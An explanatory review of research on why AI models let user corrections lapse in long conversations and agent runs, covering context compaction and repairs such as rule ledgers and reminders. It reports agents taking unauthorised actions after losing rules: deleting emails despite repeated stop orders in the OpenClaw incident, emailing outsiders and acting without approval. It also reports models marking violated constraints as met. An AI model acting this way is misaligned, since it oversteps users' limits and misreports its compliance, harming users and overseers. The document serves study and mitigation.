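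In the runs with pressure or checkpoints, the main judges found 282 cases where one of the five commercial models had stretched or violated a constraint. In those checklists, the models mentioned the constraint in 229 of these cases and marked it as met in 223, but never flagged it as a problem. A user who asks an assistant whether it followed a correction may get the same false reassurance.

### Did the later requests override the rules?

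A user who asks for one more component may be willing to exceed the original budget. Kruthof accepts that part of the effect may be models adapting to the latest request. The failures under pressure fit this explanation, since judges marked resource limits as stretched or violated 26% of the time and prohibitions only 4%. But just seven of the 234 constraints were resource limits, and a statistical test didn't show that pressure affected some types more than others.

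Kruthof argues that deference to the latest message can't be the whole explanation because models behaved so differently with identical prompts. This isn't decisive, because some models may defer more than others. A better argument is that GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed with the same requests (it fell by 0.01 points under Opus), so the requests and the rules were usually compatible.

Like a retrieval test, the restatement request directs the model to specific information, so a model that restates the rules correctly may still have given them only a small share of its attention while writing its proposal. The conversations were also short, filling at most 6.3% of a context window, and the rules came from the opening brief, not from a correction. Still, Varshney and Yadav's *StateWise* also found that a model can track a rule without obeying it.

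### Earlier answers as competition

Other text in the transcript can make a model less likely to follow a rule, even when the user makes no new demands. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks into fragments, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

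Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average scores were 39% lower when the model received the task in fragments over several messages than when it received the whole task at once. Putting the same fragments into a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the good runs with the bad ones. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. So the models could often still do the task, but success depended much more on chance. If corrections work the same way, one successful test is weak evidence that a correction will hold next time.

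Laban and colleagues identify several causes. Models attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on that answer after the user supplied the real details. They also wrote overly long replies and gave too much weight to the first and last turns. The user in these conversations adds information rather than correcting behaviour, but the model's task is similar because it has to abandon something it has already written.

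*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tested this explanation on five models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The models still lost between 14 and 22 points when the user revealed tasks in fragments. The experimenters replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and had it answer the last message again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but the edit had large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (51%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (15%).

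Some of these reversals may be noise. When the experimenters repeated 60 edits of single replies, only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Shorter text doesn't explain the average gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, "Acknowledged." raised scores by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised them by 6.8.

The effect also depended on the task. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points when models had to choose the right software commands but lowered them by 13 points in programming, perhaps because earlier code is often worth building on.

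In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real conversations, including some with corrections. In one, the user asked for code that grouped data using a method called UMAP, then told the model to use t-SNE instead. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without its previous answer in the transcript, the model wrote correct code.

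Across four models, replacing all earlier replies with a placeholder modestly lowered answer quality but left relevance about the same. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text.

A judge model found that earlier replies had contaminated 104 of 729 answers from GPT-5.2 (14.3%). The most common problem (39 cases) was that GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier answer's content or approach after the user had given a new instruction. For 96 of the contaminated answers, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the answers. The judge found no contamination in the new answers.

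That result is weaker than it appears because the judge was checking for material carried over from earlier replies, and unrelated text contains little that a model could plausibly carry over. The researchers also regenerated only answers that the judge had already flagged, so some might have passed on a second attempt anyway. The maths results are better evidence because the problems have an answer key. Removing earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy lost on problems that Laban and colleagues had split into fragments.

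*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also traces most multi-turn failures to previous responses. In most of its cases, the final answer closely resembled the previous one, even when the previous one was wrong. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* links such copying to strong attention to earlier replies. But *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* examined the internal states of one model and found that the amount of attention to a reply didn't predict whether removing that reply would help.

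In the kitchen user's conversation, deleting everything the assistant has written would remove the three original lists, but also twenty examples of prose. Deleting only the lists would better test whether they caused the relapse.

### Old values as competition

A user's earlier instructions can interfere with later ones. Psychologists call it proactive interference when something learned earlier makes it harder to recall something learned later. *Unable to Forget* tested this by giving a model a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", then asking for the latest value in each category.

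Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates per category)

Scores fall by about the same number of points each time the number of updates doubles, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. Telling models that most of the earlier entries were outdated hardly helped.

A version of the test with a fixed amount of text suggests that length isn't the main cause. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two of the categories, but was right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. However, this version varied how much the model had to report, not how many old values it had to ignore.

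*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* asked models for either the first or the latest value from the same kind of stream. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% to 3%. Accuracy for the first value stayed high up to 50 values and was still 25% at 300. When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an older value from the same category 56% of the time. In most of the remaining errors, they gave no value.

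Larger models resisted this interference better in the first study, but size barely predicted resistance in the second, which included a wider range of model designs. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of 39 models at recalling the first value and 35th at recalling the latest, while Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well at both.

A user who bans bullet points once creates very little interference of this kind. The problem is more relevant to a value that changes often, like a renovation budget. It also differs from the failures in DriftBench, because a model confused by old values would restate the wrong rule, while the DriftBench models restated the right rules but didn't follow them.

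### Misunderstanding what the user wants

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the main problem is interpretation. They say that an early guess is reasonable because training rewards models for helpfulness, but that a user who simply continues may not have accepted the guess.

They tested a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5 on four kinds of task when the user revealed the details gradually, and 72.6 with the mediator. It averaged about 91 when the user gave the full task in one message (the paper prints 92.7, but the four task scores average 91.1). With GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6 to 73.9, while using Mem0 to retrieve facts from the conversation raised it only to 56.5. This is further evidence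 that failing to retrieve the details wasn't the main problem.

I find the mediator more convincing than the theory behind it. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. But by the end of these conversations the user has revealed every detail, and models do well when they get the same details in one message. They also describe a constant performance loss of about 60% across models, but in the original results models kept roughly 60% of their performance, and the loss ranged from 34% to 50%.

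The mediator must rewrite the request using only details from the user, ignoring the AI's responses, and the assistant then answers the rewritten version. The improvement could therefore come from clarifying the user's intention, restating the details or removing the old answers, so it also doesn't show that misunderstanding was the cause.

### What each explanation predicts

Changing one thing at a time would help separate the explanations. For a correction that has started to lapse, they predict roughly the following:

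| Explanation | Restate the correction | Delete the old answers | Remove the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correction has faded with distance | Compliance returns, then fades again | No gain if filler of equal length replaces them | Little change at the same length |
| The model copies its past answers | Partial recovery, since the examples remain | Recovery if those answers broke the rule, harm if they followed it | Little change once bad answers are in the transcript |
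| Old instructions interfere with new ones | Limited recovery, since the old instructions remain | Little change, unless the answers repeat the old instructions | Little change |
| Later requests outweigh the correction | Recovery if the user makes clear which takes priority | Little change | Large recovery |
| The model misread the user's intention | Recovery if the user spells out when the rule applies | Recovery if the misreading came from those answers | Little change |

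Restating earlier details has partly restored models' scores. When Laban and colleagues added a final message repeating every detail, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway back to its single-message score of 93.0. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 50.4 to 66.5. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempt at an answer. Repeating all the details so far at every turn, without an extra attempt at the end, raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3 and GPT-4o-mini's only to 61.8.

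GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9 with the mediator and 66.5 with a final restatement, which suggests that removing old answers helps beyond restating the request. The comparison is rough because the two experiments revealed the details in different orders.

In DriftBench, the checkpoints lowered the knows-but-violates rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama. Fading can't be the main explanation for Llama if going over the brief twice made so little difference.

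Adherence was also about a third of a point higher after the same number of turns when the user applied no pressure and only said "Continue." Kruthof points out that even this word invites a model to elaborate, so the comparison may understate the effect of pressure.

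## Long agent runs: corrections undone or summarised away

These explanations all assume that the correction is still in the model's input. Suppose the kitchen assistant can also search shops and send emails, and the user has told it not to contact any contractor without asking first. After hours of work, the software replaces the conversation with a summary that lists the plan, the budget and the contractors still to approach. If the summary leaves out the instruction to ask first, the correction is no longer in the model's input.

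### How an agent works and when its history is replaced

An assistant like this is an agent, a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that most popular agents share:

1. The program adds the user's message to the history.
2. If the history has grown too long, the program compacts it.
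3. The model reads the history and replies, perhaps requesting an action such as opening a file.
4. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the history.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without requesting an action. The program then shows the user that reply and waits for the next message.

One user message can lead to dozens of model calls, each adding file contents or search results. An agent can therefore fill its context window within a single turn, and a correction can disappear before the user writes again.

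*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most programs trigger compaction when the history reaches 90% to 95% of the context window. The model doing the work usually writes the summary, which covers what it has done and what comes next. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". Developers who build on Claude can request a summary themselves, let Anthropic's software start one at a set length, or write their own summariser, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

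The full history usually stays in storage, but rereading it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that making a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Each later compaction therefore starts from the previous summary and whatever has happened since. A correction missing from one summary will also be missing from the next unless it is restated in between.

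After compaction, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, re-reads up to five recently modified files. Anthropic also tells developers to put rules that must persist in the project's main instruction file. A correction typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it or the software stores it separately.

The 9,000-token kitchen conversation would be far too short to trigger compaction. *TraceLab* (2026) found that 9.7% of the coding sessions it studied had at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7.

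### Missing from the input or present and ignored

The DriftBench models could restate the rules they broke. If a summary has left a rule out, the model can't restate it, and more attention wouldn't help. The two failures can look the same to a user.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran an experiment in which the two can be told apart. An agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, with instructions not to act until the user said so. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to carry on without authorising any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards:

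| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Included the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Left out the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |

So most, but not all, of the deletions happened when the rule was missing. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A summary can also misdescribe the task. In the paper's example, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam, so a restated rule would have conflicted with the wrong goal.

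### Which instructions the summaries leave out

Compaction can leave an agent's test scores almost unchanged. Salle and colleagues gave agents three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding software from scratch and training small language models. They varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28, while at the highest both averaged two or fewer.

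The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on the research papers when compaction came earliest and about 0.60 when it came later. But its software scores stayed flat. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

These tasks are forgiving because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved in files that it can read again. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compacted the history more harshly, to about a tenth of its length, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three. The success rate averaged 56.7% across the twelve models that wrote the summaries. In coding, success rose from 64% when compaction came early to 86% when it came late, by which time much of the work was in files. In web research, where the evidence existed only in the history, success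 fell from 53% with early compaction to 35% with late compaction. The agent was allowed only as many steps as the original run had left, which may have caused some of the failures.

A correction may exist only in the history, like the web evidence but unlike the code, so it can easily be lost when the history is summarised. The software task that Salle and colleagues used had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out an average of 1.93.

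Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably supplied more of the later summaries, which could account for part of the increase in omissions over time. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

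Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Left out of the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or change | 36.8% |

Instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared from the summaries about six times as often as feature requests. Many corrections are of these two kinds, including the kitchen user's instruction to ask before contacting contractors. Language models extracted and classified the instructions and judged whether they had survived. A second judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. The analysis covered only the summaries, so it doesn't show how often the agents later broke the missing instructions.

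Repeated compaction could make the losses much worse. If each compaction independently kept 64% of the instructions about how to work, only 17% would remain after four. The real figure may be higher, because once a rule is listed under a heading in one summary, it is easy to copy into the next one.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with summaries and other shortening methods keeping only 17% of users' constraints on average. They used mostly small models and usually placed the constraint in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. In two of the three settings, most of the methods that used a language model kept constraints better when the constraints came nearer the end of the history. A recent correction may therefore be more likely to survive than an opening rule, although this advantage would shrink as the conversation continued.

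### What agents do without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured rule violations directly. Each scripted session gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then ordinary tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's last action for a violation. With the full history, seven models broke no rules in 189 runs. After the history had been compacted once, they broke them in 30% of runs.

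They took the forbidden action in 47% of runs when Chen never gave them the rule. Compliance was therefore 53% without a rule and 70% after compaction. Applying the adjustment for behaviour that would have occurred anyway gives:

(0.70 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.36

One compaction thus removed almost two thirds of the rule's effect. Five of the seven models still took the forbidden action less often after compaction than without a rule. DeepSeek-V4 took it more often, in 59% of runs after compaction and 37% without a rule. Chen suggests from this that stating a rule and then compacting it can be worse than never stating it, but each figure comes from only 27 runs.

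GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back, which is the best evidence that the omission caused the violations. The violation rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. The model acting on the summary mattered too. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke rules in 33% of runs and DeepSeek in 93%.

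Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Most corrections resemble the company-specific rules in that the model has no other reason to follow them. In a smaller test, violations didn't increase when the rule was in a system message that compaction left unchanged, but they rose by 50 points when it was in a user message.

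Chen's summaries were deliberately short, so these rates may be too high for ordinary use. When the summary limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. One alternative that kept the oldest message along with the recent ones prevented all violations. That would protect a rule in the first message but not a correction from the middle of a conversation.

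In *Governance Decay*, whether the rule was kept usually depended on the summariser. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled this directly in *The Missing Boundary*. They tested five models in simulated workplaces, where every task could be completed in a permitted way. In one task, an agent had to prepare to reverse a faulty software release but wait for the release owner's approval before reversing it.

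The main comparison covered four kinds of work, with 100 runs in each condition:

| What the agent saw | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that kept the limits | 0% |
| Summary that left them out | 87% |

Shortening the history was therefore harmless in this test as long as the limits stayed in it. The 87% figure doesn't predict how often agents will misbehave after ordinary compaction, because the researchers deliberately removed the limits and chose four kinds of work with high violation rates. Across ten kinds of work, the violation rate without the limits was 62%, ranging from 30% to 92% depending on the model.

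In another part of the study, which covered six kinds of work, agents with the full limits in view still exceeded them in 9.3% of the runs where the software made this possible. The rate was 55% when the limits were missing.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Wang and colleagues based their inbox experiment on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She ended the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

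On the real inbox, the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described the screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes, Yue told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, but it kept running commands. Yue couldn't stop it by phone, so had to run to the computer to shut down its processes.

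Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. Nobody has independently confirmed this. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but wasn't sure that none remained. The experiment by Wang and colleagues makes Yue's account plausible, but it used a particular model and a simulated inbox, so it can't establish what happened in this case.

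Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the deletions continued after Yue sent messages to stop them. The model may never have received those messages. In the standard loop, the program accepts a new user message only after the model has stopped requesting actions. If OpenClaw worked this way, the messages would have waited in a queue while the deletions continued. If the model did receive them, it ignored a correction that was among the newest text in its input, which would be a more serious failure.

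Afterwards, the agent admitted violating the instruction, apologised, and added a new rule to its memory requiring explicit approval before acting. The apology, like the kitchen assistant's "understood", was weak evidence of how the agent would behave later.

### Repairs that agents undo

An agent can also fix a mistake and later reverse the fix. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the situation just after each mistake and had twelve other models continue from there, which produced 5,760 continuations. In each one, the model either got no help or was told that an earlier action was wrong, which action it was, or how to repair it.

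Pointing out the mistake helped very little. In a set of customer-service and banking tasks, the model repaired 9 of 455 mistakes with no help, 11 when told that there was an error, and 14 when told where the error was. It repaired 54 when given instructions for the repair. Similarly, in the trivia experiment, telling a model that it was wrong helped much less than supplying the right answer.

Dokme and colleagues then checked whether the repairs lasted when the model had received those instructions:

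| Test environment | Runs that made the repair | Later undid it |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (scripted requests) | 84 | 13 (15%) |
| τ²-bench (simulated customers) | 58 | 4 (7%) |
| AppWorld (personal apps) | 26 | 1 (4%) |

In a separate test, the software made the repair before the model continued, and the model undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. So a model may reverse a repair while finishing the task even when it didn't have to work out the repair itself.

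The paper calls these repairs corrections, but unlike a user's correction, they stay in place unless the agent acts to undo them. Once an agent has switched roaming off for the wrong line, for example, it stays off until something switches it on again. An instruction such as "ask before contacting a contractor" changes no stored setting, so the model has to apply it every time the situation arises. The 15% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often agents stop following user corrections. The runs were also short (a typical continuation took about ten model calls), so the results don't show what would happen over hours of work.

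### Recording compaction in a persistence test

If an agent breaks a correction that its summary left out, the failure still counts as a lapse, because the user never withdrew the correction. But a tester who records only the lapse can't tell whether the summariser or the model reading the summary was responsible. For every compaction, the record should include:

- the turn and token count at which it happened, and the number of compactions since the correction
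- the length that triggered it, the model that wrote the summary and the instructions that model received
- the full summary, along with any recent messages or files that the program kept
- whether the correction appears anywhere in that text

Test reports should include the compaction settings because they determine how many compactions a test contains. Inspect, the testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a default threshold of 90% of the context window for starting one type of compaction. Testers can change that threshold and the summariser's instructions.

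Some services compact conversations without leaving a clear record, but token counts can reveal the compaction. *TraceLab* counted a compaction when the input was close to the session's maximum, shrank by at least 64,000 tokens in one step, and didn't quickly grow back. A test with shorter conversations would need a smaller threshold.

With these records, a tester can separate the two sources of failure. If r is the share of summaries that keep the correction, then:

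compliance after compaction = r × (compliance when kept) + (1 − r) × (compliance when left out)

For the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, this gives 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.63 = 0.70. If the summaries had kept the rule 90% of the time and nothing else had changed, compliance would have been about 89%. In most of the remaining failures, the model would have had the rule and broken it. This estimate is rough because the 92% comes from 25 sessions.

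The test also needs comparison conversations. A tester can fork the conversation just before compaction, compact only one copy, and probe both. Wang and colleagues add two more comparisons: the full history without the rule, and a summary with the rule placed right before the probe. They then calculate:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) / (compliance with the rule restated − compliance without the rule)

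Suppose compliance is 50% without the rule, 60% after compaction and 90% with the rule restated. Effective retention is then (60 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 25%. Unlike the earlier adjustment, which used perfect compliance as the ceiling, this one uses the best compliance the model achieves from a summary.

A graph of persistence by turn can hide the effect of compaction. If a correction disappears at turn 12 in one conversation and turn 40 in another, the average will seem to decline gradually, even though each conversation changed abruptly. Plotting the results by the number of compactions since the correction would make the sudden losses visible.

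## Keeping a correction in force

If a summary leaves out a correction, the model can't follow it until the user repeats it or software adds it back automatically. Developers can also train a model to keep track of changing rules, or store corrections outside the conversation. Split-softmax and similar methods increase the share of attention an instruction receives, but most users can't apply them because they require access to the model's internals.

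### Repeating the correction

In 2024, Yan and colleagues automated the repetition with a method called recall-and-repeat. A small classifier picks out the earlier correction that best fits the user's new request. The software then puts this correction right before the request and asks the model to repeat it before answering. The table shows the percentage of applicable corrections that models followed when a conversation contained several:

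| Model and task | No help | Correction recalled | Recalled and repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, factual questions | 12.9 | 68.8 | 74.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, factual questions | 31.7 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Mistral-7B, translation | 22.9 | 61.2 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, translation | 11.6 | 45.5 | 39.6 |

Most of the gain came from placing the correction next to the request. Repeating it helped Mistral a little more but made LLaMA-2-7B worse at translation.

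Mistral at first rejected nearly all of the false corrections on factual questions. Its improvement there came mostly from recall-and-repeat getting it to go along with them, rather than from recovering corrections it had forgotten. The translation results are better evidence that the method helps with legitimate corrections.

Gamage recommends repeating rules before the turn at which compliance falls to 50%, and reports that this restores compliance without retraining. But 50% is a poor threshold for most users, because by then half the answers break the rule. Mistral Large 3 was well below 90% compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5, so a user who wanted 90% would have to start repeating the ban before then.

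### When to remind a model, and what to say

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, judge models rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the assigned behaviour disappeared.

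Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, the software added a reminder only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value:

| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona description | After drift | 38% | 12.9 |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
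| Two general sentences | After drift | 27% | 10.6 |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | After drift | 87% | 18.9 |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over sending reminders on a fixed schedule. With the same general reminders or persona descriptions, the software usually intervened four or five times when it waited for drift, compared with three times on the fixed schedule. The reminder's content mattered much more than its timing. In the most successful version, another model checked which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a short instruction about them.

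The 87% figure covers only the period after the second rating, when reminders could first have an effect. Over the whole conversation, the median score fell by 6.9 points with specific instructions and 21.0 without reminders, so the decline was about two thirds smaller with specific instructions. The model writing the instructions also received the judges' ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. Part of its advantage may therefore come from tailoring the instructions to the scored symptoms.

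The software removed each reminder after a single reply, and the effect seems to have been brief. On the fixed schedule, average scores changed by less than a point between ratings when there was a reminder and fell by about five points when there wasn't. The five-point drop includes the early decline before any reminders. A reminder typed by a user would stay in the transcript, so its effect might last longer.

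If these results carry over to corrections, the kitchen user should say "You've gone back to bullet points. Please put those items into paragraphs" instead of "Remember what I said about formatting".

### Keeping standing instructions in the input

Some software shortens a conversation by keeping only the earlier messages most relevant to the new question. This can drop a correction about style, because a question about a contractor's quote, for example, has nothing in common with a message about bullet points.

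In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. A small classifier identifies user messages that apply to all later answers, and the software puts them at the start of the model's input at every turn. It includes other parts of the history only if they are relevant to the current question.

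Removing the separate section lowered the score for following instructions from 8.18 to 1.95. Without it, the software could drop an instruction from the input, so the result mainly shows how badly selection by topic handles standing rules. On conversations of more than 60 turns, the complete system scored 7.36 out of 10 for answer quality, compared with 6.32 when the model received the full history. It also cut average response time from 27 seconds to 9. The tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters.

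The published procedure adds instructions to the section but never removes them. If a user asked for bullet points and later asked for prose, the section would contain both requests at every later turn.

### A ledger for the kitchen conversation

Zhu's system, ReBIND, handles withdrawn rules by keeping a ledger. Each entry contains a rule's wording, its status and a program that checks whether an answer follows the rule. When the user withdraws a rule, it stops applying, but its entry stays in the ledger as a tombstone. Before each answer, the software compiles the current rules into a single specification.

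Suppose the kitchen user asks for a cost estimate at the end of every answer at turn 2, bans bullet points at turn 4 and cancels the cost estimates at turn 10. The ledger would look like this:

| Rule | Check | Before the correction (turn 3) | After the correction (turn 4) | After the withdrawal (turn 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with a cost estimate | Last line contains a price | In force | In force | Withdrawn |
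| Write in paragraphs, without bullet points | No line begins with a bullet | No entry | In force | In force |

At turn 3, the compiled request might be "Compare these tiles. End with a cost estimate." At turn 24, it would be "Explain what to look for in a contractor's quote. Write in paragraphs, without bullet points." The instruction to include a cost estimate is still in the ledger, but the model no longer receives it.

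### What ReBIND gained and cost

Zhu tested the ledger on RELAPSE-Code, the programming benchmark in which users cancel a function they had requested. Every method had the same token budget and number of attempts:

| Method | Programs containing the cancelled function |
|---|---|
| Retry after checks that ignore withdrawals | 25.0% |
| Retry after checks that use the ledger | 2.5% |
| Compile the current rules before answering | 0% |

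In the main comparison, compiling reduced relapse by 19.2 percentage points (95% interval 13.4 to 25.1) compared with checks that ignored withdrawals. This estimate is smaller than the 25 points in the table because it uses only pairs in which both programs could be scored.

That baseline was weak because its checker had no record of the withdrawal and so couldn't flag the cancelled function. Once the checker could use the ledger, compiling in advance improved the result by only about 1.2 points, so most of the benefit came from recording the withdrawal.

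The zero is also unsurprising, because the compiled request replaces the conversation and omits the cancelled function. Replacing the conversation works when the request contains everything the model needs. If the kitchen user asks "What about the second one?", the software has to include some of the earlier conversation, which may bring back old instructions and bulleted answers.

Compiling used 1.49 times as many tokens per completed task. In a separate comparison, it lowered the task score by 3.4 points and raised the share of programs that the checker couldn't parse from 0.2% to 6.0%. Kimi K2.7 Code returned nothing for 20% of compiled requests, even after Zhu raised the output limit.

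Zhu then added further repairs, such as repeating a missed rule in a final checklist or starting the model's answer with the opening of a code block. Choosing the repair according to the error gave a final pass rate of 89.3%, compared with 91.0% for retrying with a list of violations. The difference could easily be chance, but the 95% interval excludes a gain of 1.3 points or more from choosing the repair this way. Only 9% of programs failed under the simpler method, which left little room for improvement.

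A single sentence can provide part of the benefit with much less overhead. Zhu's note that the function was cancelled lowered relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%. With an irrelevant note of similar length, relapse was 14.0%, so the content mattered. A note that gave a positive replacement for the cancelled rule lowered relapse to 4.7%.

### Why a "do not follow" list backfired

Varshney and Yadav also tested ledgers, but put the list of rules before each user message instead of replacing the conversation. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

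| List before each message | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 13.0 |
| Rules in force | 87.7 | 14.8 |
| Rules in force, plus withdrawn rules under "do not follow" | 87.1 | 38.0 |

Listing the rules in force helped the model follow them but didn't reduce relapse. Naming the withdrawn rules nearly tripled it.

Varshney and Yadav's explanation is priming, meaning that a recent mention of a behaviour makes the model more likely to produce it. If "exactly three bullet points" is listed under a heading for rules not to follow, a model that fails to apply the heading is left with a clear instruction to write three bullets.

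Naming a withdrawn rule isn't always harmful, as Zhu's cancellation note showed. When Varshney and Yadav trained Llama to write its own list of rules, leaving out the withdrawn ones didn't reduce relapse. The damage may come from showing the full text of the old rules to a model without that training at every turn. Until someone tests this, the safer choice is to list only what the model should do now.

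Both ledgers also depended on having the right rules. Zhu's rules came from templates, and Varshney and Yadav's software took the correct list from the script. When Llama had to write the list without being trained to, the list was almost always wrong. Software for real conversations would have to work out whether "maybe skip the prices for now" withdraws a rule or suspends it for one answer.

### Training a model to track and obey rules

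Varshney and Yadav's main proposal, StateWise, trains the model to maintain its own list. It has three stages:

1. The model learns from examples to follow single-turn rules, summarise a conversation as lists of active and withdrawn rules, and answer with those lists available.
2. The model generates its own lists and answers for new conversations. The software keeps a turn for further training only if the lists are exactly right, the answer follows every active rule, and it doesn't follow a withdrawn one that counts towards relapse.
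3. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same conversation. Most pairs contrast an answer that follows a withdrawn rule with one that passes every check, and training makes the second kind more likely.

The results on 300 new conversations, including some unfamiliar kinds of rules, were (in percent):

| Llama-3.1-8B | Persistence | Relapse | Conversations without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
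| Before training | 79.9 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| After stage 2 | 85.3 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| After stage 3 | 83.4 | 9.4 | 37.0 |

After the second stage, the model wrote exactly the right lists on 92% of turns in conversations with familiar rules. It could therefore record that a rule had been withdrawn and still follow that rule, much as the DriftBench models restated rules they broke.

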